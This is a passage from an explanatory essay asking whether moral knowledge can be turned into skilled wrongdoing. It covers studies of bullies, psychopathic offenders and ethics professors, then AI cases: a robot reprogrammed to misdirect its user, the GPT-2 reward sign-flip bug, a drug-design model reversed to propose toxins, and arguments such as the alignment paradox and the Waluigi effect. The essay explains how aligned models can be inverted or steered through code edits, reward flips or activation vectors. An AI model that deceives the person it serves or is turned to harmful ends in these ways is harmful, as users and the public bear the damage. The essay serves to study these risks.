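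People in a hurry may not have been answering the question they were asked. "You can't do that!" often means that you mustn't. In one story from the later paper, Emily discovers that the cake she baked for her son's class contains nuts, and one of the children is allergic. Participants made moral judgements about 240 actions, such as serving ice cream instead or lying that the cake is nut-free. When they had to hurry, they were more likely to say that improbable, irrational and impossible actions weren't permissible. They may have given the same quick "no" to any option that seemed bad or strange, whatever the question was.

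Phillips has a partial answer to this. He and Cushman also studied judgements about whether someone was forced to act, which depend on what else the person could have done. These judgements followed people's hurried answers about what was possible, not their considered ones. So the hurried answers seem to reflect something people rely on in other judgements, not just a careless use of the word "impossible".

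The more important gap is that the experimenters supplied the immoral options. The time a person takes to reject "sneak onto a bus" doesn't show whether, or how early, they would have thought of it on their own. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews research on which actions people consider, and concludes that by default they consider those that are both likely and generally valuable. This makes it plausible that wrong options often don't occur to people, but experiments in which people judge a list of options can't show that directly.

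Even if immoral options fail to occur to people, this protects mainly against hasty wrongdoing. Colin has weeks to plan, and most participants needed only a few seconds to see that the immoral option was possible. Even when hurried, people said more than half the time that such options were possible.

A moral agent still needs to be able to use its inert knowledge to prevent wrong. Phillips has suggested that people have two ways of thinking about what might happen. They use one, which morality limits, for their own actions and those of people close to them. They use the other to foresee what else people might do, because, as he says in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), "it would be a terrible idea" never to consider that something bad could happen to you. This would be a very good arrangement for a moral agent, but the experiments don't establish it. Josh was a stranger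 in a story, and people in a hurry still tended to rule out his immoral options. Their answers changed because they had time to think, not because of whose actions they were considering.

It is also unclear whether the filter has much to do with morality. People in a hurry tended to rule out selling the car for a ride, which is foolish but wrongs nobody. Cushman told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that ordinary people want to be practical, so they focus on the options worth their time. If so, what the filter excludes depends on what a person values. A habitual thief in Josh's position might think of stealing a car before he thought of taking a taxi.

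## Comparisons between people: bullies, psychopathic offenders and ethics professors

Training people to be cruel to see how good they become at it would be unethical, so researchers compare people who already differ. Some study whether cruel people understand others unusually well, and some study whether people who know a lot about morality behave unusually well.

### What people do with emotional skill

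Some people know how to manage their feelings so that a situation turns out well, for example by calming down before a difficult meeting. *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (Côté, DeCelles and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this knowledge helps kind and unkind people alike. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* summarizes the study for general readers.

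In one study, people reported how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of who they are, which psychologists call *moral identity*. They then played a game in which each chose how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but if everyone took the maximum, there would be no lottery. People with a strong moral identity treated the group better, and the connection was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotion.

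The other study measured Machiavellianism, partly by whether people agreed that "anyone who completely trusts anyone else is asking for trouble." Machiavellian people reported doing more things like embarrassing someone in public at work, and again the connection was stronger among those who were better at regulating emotion. This makes sense, because someone who wants to humiliate a colleague will do it better if he can keep his temper until the right moment.

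We would expect this of a two-way skill. The skill made the kind people act more kindly and the manipulative people act more nastily. But the two studies measured very different things, a choice in a game and people's own reports of their behaviour, and neither showed the same person using the skill both ways. The second also measured how often people mistreated colleagues, which doesn't tell us whether those who did it often were skilled at it or just unpleasant.

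*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Relationship Between Emotional Intelligence and Emotional Manipulation* later pooled many studies, covering 5,687 people, and found weaker and less consistent connections. People who rated their own emotional abilities highly scored slightly higher on one scale of selfish manipulation, with a correlation of 0.10. But the correlation was −0.16 between emotional intelligence measured as a personality trait and a scale of how people make others feel worse.

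The difference may arise because the first manipulation scale is largely about whether people know how to do things such as making someone uneasy, while the second is more about whether they do them. If so, emotionally intelligent people are slightly more able to manipulate others but slightly less inclined to, which fits the distinction between ability and disposition. Both correlations are tiny, though, and based on self-reports.

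Miao, Humphrey and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits*, also found that people with more emotional intelligence tend to be less Machiavellian. So skilled manipulators like those in the second study by Côté and colleagues do exist, but they are less common than they would be if skill and character were unrelated.

### Do bullies read minds well?

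In 1999, Jon Sutton, Peter Smith and John Swettenham told stories to 193 children aged seven to ten and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Ringleaders of bullying did better than their followers, the victims, and the children who defended the victims. The researchers were challenging psychologists' earlier assumption that children bully because they don't understand how much it hurts.

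The idea is plausible, especially for bullying that works through other people. A girl who wants a classmate left out of a party has to know whom the host listens to and which rumour the host would believe. Sutton and his colleagues also suggested that bullies might sharpen their understanding of others by finding new ways to hurt them.

Imuta, Song and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates*, pooled 128 later studies of 187,454 children and teenagers in 31 countries. They separated theory of mind, which the studies measured with tests, from empathy, which the studies measured with questionnaires. The correlations with each role were:

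| | Bullies | Followers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding emotionally to others' feelings (questionnaire) | −0.18 | −0.22 | 0.26 |
| Understanding others' feelings (questionnaire) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.18 |
| Working out others' feelings (test) | −0.04 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Working out others' beliefs and intentions (test) | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

None of the test results for bullies or followers differs reliably from zero. The average bully therefore seems to understand other children about as well as anyone else, but to care less about their feelings.

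Imuta and colleagues point out that averaging two kinds of bully could produce a correlation of zero. Some popular teenagers bully to gain power and seem socially skilled, while others lash out when they feel threatened and seem slightly less skilled than average. The form of bullying made no difference, although that may be because children who bully in one way often bully in several. If the mix of bullies fully explained the result, we might expect social understanding to matter more for spreading rumours than for hitting people.

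The contrast between caring and understanding is also less certain than it looks, because part of it may come from the method. No study measured empathy with a test or theory of mind with a questionnaire. The second and third rows of the table describe nearly the same ability, but bullies show a deficit only on the questionnaire. An earlier meta-analysis found that people's ratings of how well they understand feelings explained only about 1 percent of the variation in their test scores. Imuta and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires may instead measure whether a child is motivated to think about how others feel, which would fit the idea that bullies don't care.

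The defenders matter more for the knowledge claim. They did better than other children on the tests, perhaps because a defender has to notice that a boy hates the jokes about his weight even though he laughs along, and then find a way to stop the jokes without making things worse for him. If so, children who protect others tend to have more of the understanding that a manipulative bully would want.

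The correlation is modest (0.24, or about 6 percent of the variation), and popularity may explain some of it. Popular children risk less by standing up to a bully, and they get more practice at understanding their friends. The test questions are also about characters in stories, so a child could pass all the tests without knowing what would humiliate a particular classmate.

### Do psychopathic offenders know right from wrong?

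*Psychopathy* is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation of others and impulsiveness. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 1 to 4.5 percent of adults and 10 to 35 percent of offenders or prisoners are psychopathic. In prisons, clinicians usually assess psychopathy with a checklist, based on interviews and records. Most people have some of the traits to some degree, so researchers also study them in students and the general public.

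Psychiatrists long believed that psychopathic people cannot tell right from wrong. Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, traces this idea to the American physician Benjamin Rush in the eighteenth century. Hervey Cleckley, whose 1941 book shaped the modern diagnosis, compared the condition to colour blindness. He thought psychopathic people could repeat the right words about good and evil and say that they understood, without realising that they didn't.

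The best-known evidence comes from Robert Blair, who in 1995 gave psychopathic offenders a task that psychologists had designed for children. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopathic offenders often failed to draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to say that even breaches of convention were wrong no matter who permitted them, as Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*.

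A prisoner who calls everything wrong might be morally blind, or might just want to seem reformed. To keep that strategy from working, Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, made 109 offenders choose whether each act was a moral or a conventional wrong. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders performed, but intelligence and some of the individual traits that make up psychopathy did.

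Levy objects that the forced choice made the task easier, and that offenders with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, did worse. The objection has some force, since an intelligent man could sort the acts by guessing what other people would say. But it also shows how little Blair's original result can support. Aharoni and colleagues concluded only that the data are insufficient to show that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

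Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) went further in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. In one kind of dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one person instead. In another, you can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to flip switches than to push people, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups.

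With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the eleven dilemmas about physically harming someone to help others, these men approved of the harm more often than the other groups, and in four of those the gap was between 20 and 40 percent. Either chance or a moderate difference in moral outlook could explain this. The dilemmas also used the question "Would you?", which isn't quite the same as asking whether an act is right.

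The title's "don't care" claim has even less support. Unlike the other participants, the psychopathic men showed no significant rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a standard stress test. That suggests they stay calm under pressure. It doesn't show that they are indifferent to what they believe is wrong, though their crimes are better evidence of that.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies of 4,376 people. People with more psychopathic traits gave slightly more unusual answers to moral problems. The correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which is not reliably different from zero. The true correlation may therefore be smaller than 0.14, although the difference between published and unpublished studies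 could be due to chance.

Even this small correlation may not reflect a lack of moral knowledge. In the trolley problems, the researchers counted a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several as abnormal, so a sincere utilitarian philosopher, who thinks we should always do whatever produces the best results, would look morally deficient. Other studies in the analysis used tests of moral reasoning, which ask people to rank reasons for and against, say, stealing a drug to save a dying wife. In those studies, the correlation was 0.10, which wasn't statistically significant.

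### Understanding morality or repeating it

These results fit two very different explanations. Psychopathic people may understand morality and not care about it. Or they may "know the words, but not the music," a phrase from 1962 that Marshall and colleagues quote. Just as a tourist can learn which hand not to eat with, a psychopathic person can learn that people disapprove of pushing strangers off bridges without understanding why it is wrong.

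*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) supports the second picture. Cardinale and Marsh argue that standard dilemmas test whether people grasp abstract principles, which someone could do without any feeling for what it is like to be frightened or hurt. They asked separately about causing emotional distress and causing physical harm, and found that psychopathy did affect people's judgments.

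Other studies support the first picture more. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013), Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues asked students whether an action was acceptable and whether they would do it. Psychopathic traits made a difference only to what the students said they would do. Marshall and colleagues also examined questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant. More psychopathic people gave less weight to harm, with a correlation of −0.26. They may well understand perfectly that an act would hurt someone but not think this matters much.

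A study reported in *Beyond Trolleyology* tried to distinguish between the two explanations. Some participants judged whether they found an action acceptable, and others judged whether society would. If psychopathic people only lacked concern, they should have predicted society's view as well as anyone else. The results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Psychopathic people seem to differ somewhat from others in what they think society accepts, as well as in their own standards.

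The people grouped together in this debate may also be very different from one another. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, different psychopathic traits predict opposing moral decisions, so their effects could cancel out in a total score.

Sackris thinks the search for a moral deficit is misconceived. He argues that people have no special faculty for moral judgment, only a general ability to judge that they use for moral and other questions alike. If so, nobody could lose the ability to make moral judgments while keeping the ability to make other kinds. He also points out that researchers disagree about which part of the brain is supposed to be at fault. One pooled analysis of brain scans found reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions, but a later one that included many of the same studies didn't.

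His argument is a good reason to doubt that psychopathy switches off a moral module, but Cleckley's comparison suggests a reply. A colour-blind man with sound judgment fails to sort red apples from green ones because he lacks the information. Similarly, someone could have excellent general judgment and still lack the emotional response that helps other people recognise an act as cruel.

The dispute bears on whether moral judgment itself motivates people to act. It matters less for targeted wrongdoing, since a swindler can know what will fool a widow whether he really grasps moral claims or can only repeat them.

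### How well do psychopathic people understand others?

Song and colleagues pooled 42 studies of 7,463 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on tests of theory of mind, with a correlation of −0.13. The deficit was a little larger for the traits that include callousness, lying and manipulation than for impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. This is mild evidence against the portrayal of psychopathic people in popular books and films as brilliant manipulators who easily read their victims.

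So people with more of the traits we most associate with manipulation are slightly worse at working out what others think. This fits the finding by Wright and colleagues that they don't lie any better than others. Perhaps successful manipulators are common enough to notice but too rare to raise the average. Or perhaps many psychopathic people get what they want by being willing to try things that others wouldn't. For example, a man who asks forty acquaintances for an urgent loan doesn't need much insight if he only needs one to agree and doesn't mind losing the rest as friends.

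The relation is weak, and in studies of only prisoners and psychiatric patients it wasn't reliably different from zero. Those people had been caught or had come to a doctor's attention. A very skilful psychopathic fraudster might avoid prison and never take part in a psychology experiment.

If ordinary insight is enough for a good deal of manipulation, most decent people already have enough of it. That supports the knowledge claim, because a manipulator would usually differ from his neighbours in what he is willing to do. But it is weak evidence about crimes that take more than ordinary insight, such as gaining a suspicious victim's trust over many months.

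### Do ethics professors behave better?

Whether or not psychopathic offenders have moral knowledge, professors of ethics surely have a lot of one kind. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years studying whether it makes ethicists behave better. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors from other departments in five American states about such things as voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity, donating blood and eating meat. Besides these self-reports, they checked voting records and sent emails that seemed to come from students to see who would answer.

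Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the other professors. The clearest gap between their opinions and their conduct was over meat. Sixty percent of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 percent of the other philosophers and 19 percent of the professors in other fields. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, almost the same share as among the professors as a whole. In an earlier study of university libraries, Schwitzgebel had found that obscure recent books on ethics, which mostly professors and advanced students would borrow, were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than similar books on other areas of philosophy.

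Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries and published the results in 2019. Again, ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues on the great majority of issues. The exception was eating meat, which these ethicists disapproved of more and reported doing less.

Ethical argument can therefore sometimes affect what people do. Schwitzgebel found the same in a later experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer. Students who discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat later bought fewer meals containing meat. The comparison of professors also can't rule out a wider effect. Ethics may attract people who worry about their own conduct, and years of study may have raised them from slightly below average to average.

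It is also doubtful that ethics professors are unusually competent morally. They know theories and can see what is wrong with an argument, but moral competence also involves noticing what matters in a particular situation. A professor who has published on the duties of friendship may fail to notice that his friend is miserable. So these studies show that one kind of moral knowledge adds little to good conduct, but not that moral competence adds little. They also don't test whether the professors could deliberately harm someone, since skipping an election or ignoring an email takes no skill.

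### People who changed

Knowing what is right does not guarantee doing it, and people can behave well without unusual moral or social knowledge. Some offenders can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of manners but still rob people. Many chemists who have never read any moral philosophy treat others at least as well as ethicists do, and many children who defend their classmates are no better than average at inferring other people's mental states.

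These studies don't test the inversion claim, because nobody in them was a reliably good person whose values were then reversed. Song and colleagues note that psychopathic traits often appear in childhood and stay fairly stable, so a typical psychopathic offender probably never resembled the hospice nurse, who cared about his patients and so learned what they feared. The offender shows that someone can learn about people without caring much about them, but not how much the nurse would still know, or go on learning, if he stopped caring.

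The closest thing to a reversal in this research is the effect of damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion. Cima and colleagues discuss patients with this damage, who have trouble feeling empathy, guilt and embarrassment but judge most moral dilemmas as other people do. The main difference is that they are more willing to approve of physically harming one person to save several. Apparently, a person can lose much of their moral feeling while keeping most of their ability to make moral judgments.

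That is some evidence that concern and knowledge can separate within one person, although the researchers compared the patients with other people, not with the same patients before the injury. The finding isn't evidence that the patients became competent wrongdoers. They also tend to lose self-control, and someone who can't control his impulses would struggle to put small errors into a colleague's spreadsheets for weeks without giving himself away.

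## Machines whose goal was reversed

Brain injuries that dull people's concern for others also tend to damage their self-control. In some machines, by contrast, a programmer can reverse the machine's goal with one small edit and leave its abilities intact.

### A robot that helps with a shell game

In a shell game, a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups, shuffles them and takes bets on where it is. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) imagine a player whose robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision. Walter points out the right cup and stops her if she reaches for a wrong one.

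They built a simple version with two humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall. One was the assistant and the other stood in for the human player. Two spots on the floor served as buttons, one correct and one wrong, and walking onto a spot counted as pressing it. The researchers told the assistant which button was correct, but the player just set off towards one of them. About once a second, the assistant's software ran three modules:

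- The *generation module* lists five things the assistant could do: nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button or point to the right button.
- The *prediction module* estimates where both robots would end up after each action. It infers the player's goal from the direction she is walking in. If the two paths would bring the robots within half a metre of each other, it predicts that both will stop, because both run software to avoid collisions. If the assistant points to a button, it predicts that the player will go there.
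- The *evaluation module* scores the predicted outcomes and makes the assistant take the action with the highest score, provided that the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 0.2.

The score for each robot is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − t)))

where d is the robot's final distance from the wrong button in metres, β is 10 and t is 0.25. A robot that ends up on the wrong button scores about 0.076, and one that ends up a metre away scores about 0.999.

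If the player is walking towards the wrong button and the assistant does nothing, she will end up on it and score 0.076. If the assistant points to the correct button, she will turn round and score about 0.999, assuming the buttons are at least a metre apart. An assistant that aims only to raise her score will therefore point. In the trials, the assistant pointed and she changed course.

### Three robots from one line of code

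The software works out a score for the player, q_h, and one for the assistant, q_e. A single line then combines them into the number that decides what the assistant does. Vanderelst and Winfield tried three versions of that line:

| Final score | If the player heads for the correct button | If the player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful: q = q_h | The assistant does nothing and she wins | It points to the correct button and she wins |
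| Competitive: q = q_e | It heads for the correct button and blocks her | It goes to the correct button and she loses |
| Aggressive: q = −q_h | It points to the wrong button and she loses | It does nothing and she loses |

In the aggressive version, sending the player to the wrong button scores −0.076 and letting her win scores −0.999. The robot chooses the higher-scoring action, so it misdirects her, although it gains nothing by doing so. All three robots use the same generation and prediction modules.

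The correct button is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so a helpful robot has to be able to point both ways. This means it can also point to the wrong button. Its pointing is a clear example of a two-way skill, like a healer's ability to both warm and cool the body.

The aggressive robot is a much weaker example of competence at targeted wrongdoing, because it succeeds only if the player goes wherever it points. A real woman who had lost three games on Walter's advice would stop taking it, much as the patients of the nurse who turned cruel would stop confiding in him. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that harming people effectively takes knowledge of their weaknesses, desires and emotions, and that ethical robots will eventually need the same knowledge. That is close to the knowledge claim, but their experiment hardly tests it, because the assistant's only information about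 the player is which way she is walking and that she does what it suggests.

### Winfield's change of mind

The 2016 paper and the version published two years later report the same experiments but differ in their advice. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots and called for laws to prevent their misuse. Winfield wrote in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that the benefits far outweighed the risks, and suggested that a robot could check its ethical rules with a secure server before using them.

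By contrast, Vanderelst and Winfield conclude in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018) that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into machines such as driverless cars. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he was now "not so sure" of his earlier view.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers and about owners who change a robot's ethical settings, but most of all about hackers. Someone who breaks into a fleet of ordinary driverless cars still has to work out how to turn them into weapons. They argue that if the cars have explicit ethical rules, a few lines of code control how the cars treat people, so the hacker knows what to change. Encryption and secure servers would help, but a determined attacker might steal the keys.

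Cave and colleagues (2019), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, take this worry seriously but point out that machines without ethical reasoning are also vulnerable, and that adding it might make some of them harder to corrupt. They also describe machines that are safe because of fixed limits. A cash machine pays out only to someone with a valid card and PIN, up to a certain amount. A hacker could remove those limits and empty it, but couldn't make it pick out the customer who can least afford to lose money, because it doesn't assess how customers fare.

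A cash machine isn't morally competent, though, so it isn't a counterexample to the inversion claim. Cave and colleagues think machines need ethical reasoning when nobody can write a precise rule in advance, such as when a care robot has to judge whether reminding a patient to take her medicine is helpful or overbearing. So fixed limits seem to work best where moral competence isn't needed.

Vanderelst and Winfield also say that the machinery of an ethical robot "can always be corrupted". That is a broad claim to base on one design, though few others existed to test. *Machine Ethics*, an overview that Winfield co-wrote, counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots.

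### The night GPT-2 learned the wrong lesson

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI accidentally reversed the goal of GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI was training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Human raters judged its continuations, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their judgements. GPT-2 then learned to write text that the reward model would score highly.

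A model that practises for a high score and nothing else soon stops writing English. In one test, a continuation included the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Ziegler and colleagues therefore added a penalty for straying from the way the original GPT-2 wrote. The total reward for a piece of text was

R = r − βK

where r is the reward model's score and K is the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model is to write that text than the original was. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, and has nothing to do with the β in the robot's score.

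Then someone reorganised the code and introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole of R gives −r + βK, which rewards the model for abandoning normal English, so the usual result would be gibberish. But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The penalty had now changed sign twice, which left it as it was, and the model trained on −r − βK. (OpenAI hasn't published the faulty code, but this reading fits its account, and Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, reconstructs the accident in much the same way.)

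The raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Raters typically returned their judgements within about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), so some of them probably saw what was happening. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any rater stop the training could have prevented this.

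With the penalty in place, normal training would ideally produce a model that writes each text with a probability proportional to ρ × exp(r/β), where ρ is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write it. The bug changed this to ρ × exp(−r/β), and the model stayed fluent because ρ was still a factor.

If β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write a cheerful sentence that scores +2 and a lewd one that scores −2, normal training makes the cheerful sentence about 55 times likelier than the lewd one, and reversed training does the opposite. If a string of gibberish scores −5, but the original model is a billion times less likely to write it than the lewd sentence, reversed training raises the odds of gibberish relative to the lewd sentence by a factor of only about 20, so the gibberish is still about 50 million times less likely. The reversed model keeps GPT-2's command of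 English because that is in ρ, which the bug didn't change.

Ziegler and colleagues call the result "maximally bad output", but it was the worst only by the standard in the raters' instructions. The model wrote the same sort of thing whatever the passage, so the output had no chosen victim and was more like the spammer's lottery notice than like targeted wrongdoing. The accident does show that a reward model built to encourage good text can identify bad text well enough to train a model to write it.

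GPT-2 could already write before its goal was reversed. This matters because a reversed goal can redirect abilities that a machine already has, but may be a poor way to teach them. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion that refers to the accident, one commenter argues that a system trained from scratch on a reversed goal will probably fail to learn anything, as had happened many times in the commenter's own work. The commenter finds a harmful reversal more plausible if someone gives a goal to a system that is already capable.

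### A drug-design program that looked for poisons

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. Its researchers ran the experiment after the organisers of an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked the company to talk about how people might misuse such technology. The company's software proposed new molecules and normally penalised predicted toxicity, but the researchers changed it so that toxicity was rewarded. Within hours the program had proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent.

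Two of the researchers, Urbina and Ekins, were uncomfortable and wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. They decided not to take the computer work any further.

The experiment shows how easily someone can redirect such a program, but nobody made any of the molecules, so it doesn't show whether they are as toxic as the program predicted. Some predictions may well be wrong, especially for molecules unlike those the program learned from. A poisoner with a list of candidates would still have to make the substance, get it to a victim and avoid arrest.

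Still, this is good evidence for something like the knowledge claim in medicine. The program could avoid poisons only because it could predict which molecules were poisonous. A cruder filter that rejected every doubtful molecule might also have protected patients, and would have been less useful to a poisoner, but it would have discarded many promising medicines.

### Why these reversals worked

In all three systems, one part proposes actions, sentences or molecules, and a separate evaluator scores them. The evaluator covers both good and bad outcomes, and someone can set the first part to optimize for either.

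The reversals were also selective. The aggressive robot kept its accurate predictions, and GPT-2 kept its penalty for bad English. If the bug had reversed that penalty only once, the model would probably have produced nonsense. Similarly, reversing every trait of a brave and patient woman would make her an incompetent villain.

A machine of this design takes the action with the highest score, so a minus sign makes it take the one with the lowest. But that will reliably produce a competent wrongdoer only under certain conditions:

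- *The evaluator has to rank bad outcomes correctly.* An agent that knows only which actions are off limits, like the rule-keeper with its five actions, can't find the worst of them.
- *Harmful options have to be on the list.* If the shell-game software discarded the option of pointing to the wrong button before scoring, the reversed assistant could still get in the player's way but couldn't misdirect her. This is weak protection, because someone who can edit the evaluator can probably remove the filter too.
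- *Predictions have to be accurate for harmful actions.* A robot that has only ever seen people follow good advice may not know how they react to bad advice.
- *The agent's knowledge must not depend on the goal that someone reversed.* The aggressive robot passes easily, because the researchers told it the correct button before every trial whatever it was going to do. The hospice nurse fails, because he learned what his patients feared by caring about them.

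An agent can have consistent preferences without having an evaluator that anyone could edit. Someone might object that economists can describe anyone with orderly preferences as if she were maximising a number, and that the sign of any number can be reversed. But reversing the sign changes only the description. If an economist scored everything Ruth might do to her father and put a minus sign in front of each score, Ruth would still be kind to him.

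These cases prove that someone can invert a machine with a separate evaluator if the other conditions hold. They don't prove this for every morally competent agent, because none of the three systems was morally competent to begin with. The robot came closest, but its programmers had already decided what mattered in the game and written it into a formula about distance.

A defender of the inversion claim can reply that a much better robot of the same design might be morally competent, and that changing a single line of code could still reverse its goal. This seems right, because improving the evaluator doesn't stop someone from reversing the sign of its output, and a more accurate evaluator would make the reversed robot more dangerous. People who write about language models call a similar worry the alignment paradox. Good values and a good understanding of people would not protect a machine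 of this kind from someone who can edit its code.

### Keeping away from the worst outcome

If a more complete evaluator does more harm when someone reverses it, designers could leave the worst outcomes out of it. Yudkowsky (2017) proposed this in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, two years before OpenAI's accident. He was concerned with a far more powerful AI and with fates worse than death, such as being kept alive to be tortured.

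Suppose an AI's developers managed to write down everything people value as a single function, V. Adding a minus sign would turn an agent that maximises V into one that maximises −V, which would seek the worst possible future. A blackmailer could also use V to find the most effective threat against the original agent, which would be to bring about the outcome where V is lowest.

Yudkowsky first considers a decoy. The developers could give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W treats the existence of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless code on it as the worst possible event. If an error reversed U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone would die, but nobody would be tortured. But an AI that was working properly might realise that the only reason anyone would ever make such papers is that its own goal forbids them. It would then have a reason to leave W out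 of any successor it built. The AI might keep W if the decoy were an event that would sometimes happen anyway, but the developers would have to give that event little weight, or the AI would spend all its effort preventing it.

He prefers not to write down V at all. An early AI would have a limited task and would avoid affecting the world in ways its operators hadn't approved. Its goal would contain no description of fates worse than death, so reversing the goal wouldn't aim the AI at them.

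This doesn't protect against ordinary disasters. Yudkowsky thinks that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it, and that developers can only try hard to prevent the error that turns one into the other. We accept a similar risk with calculators, since one that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close to one that gives −34. But far fewer designs lead to fates worse than death than to extinction, so he thinks designers can stay well away from them.

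The accident at OpenAI illustrates the idea on a small scale. The instructions to raters singled out explicit text as strongly negative, which helped the reward model learn which text to score lowest. If the raters had treated gloomy, dull and explicit continuations as equally bad, the reversed model might have written a lot of gloomy fiction instead.

The proposal requires anyone who wants a morally competent machine to give up a lot. Yudkowsky accepts that it rules out teaching early systems human values in general, because a system with enough information to work out V can also work out what would be worst. An early system might still learn from examples in which people give death and every fate worse than death the same label, "bad".

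But a dying woman might ask such a system whether to refuse a treatment that would keep her alive in agony for another month. Its goal counts her death and her agony as equally bad, so it can't weigh one against the other for her. Its information about her might still include the fact that she dreads the agony more, and a sign error alone wouldn't turn that fact into a goal. But if the fact played no part in how the system scored her options, the system couldn't use it to help her either.

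## Language models retrained into bad behaviour

A released language model usually has no line of code that scores outcomes, so nobody can reverse the model by adding a minus sign. Its developers may have used a reward model in training, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but the finished model normally runs without one. Whatever it has learned about good and bad is somewhere in the billions of numbers that make up its network. There are two reasons to think that moral training may still leave something there that is easy to reverse.

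### The alignment paradox

In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, a 2025 opinion column in *Communications of the ACM*, West and Aydin argue that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier they may make it for someone else to turn it against those values. A model can't represent what is good without also representing what is bad. Training sharpens this distinction and may also separate it from everything else the model represents, such as the topic of a question. An attacker could then reverse the model's values without changing its other abilities.

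Their clearest illustration is geometrical. As a model prepares an answer, its internal state is a long list of numbers, or vector. Suppose that question x is about Vladimir Putin and that v(x) is the state that leads to a neutral answer. The state that leads to a pro-Putin answer is then roughly

v⁺(x) ≈ v(x) + C

where C is the same vector whatever the question. Adding C makes the answer more favourable to Putin, and subtracting it makes the answer less favourable. If alignment training separates good answers from bad ones as neatly as this, a single vector could turn a good model bad. In a poorly aligned model the two kinds of state overlap more, so the same push would often miss.

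West and Aydin suggest that the change needed to corrupt a model gets smaller as the model gets better. This differs from the inversion claim, which says that a small change always suffices. Evidence that models are easy or hard to corrupt wouldn't settle whether West and Aydin are right unless it compared better models with worse ones.

### The Waluigi effect

The second argument is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 online essay, Nardo argues that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit the opposite property.

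One reason is that people tend to write down rules where others break them. If an online forum forbids discussing pink elephants, a newcomer will guess that its users keep bringing them up. Nardo imagines instructions for a chatbot called Bob, who hates croissants. A reader who met Bob on the first page of a novel might suspect that he secretly loves them, and a model that has learned to continue human writing may expect the same.

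The other reason is that "traits are complex, valences are simple." It takes a lot of information to specify what politeness is, but hardly any to specify whether a character is polite or rude. Nardo measures how hard a character is to summon by

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

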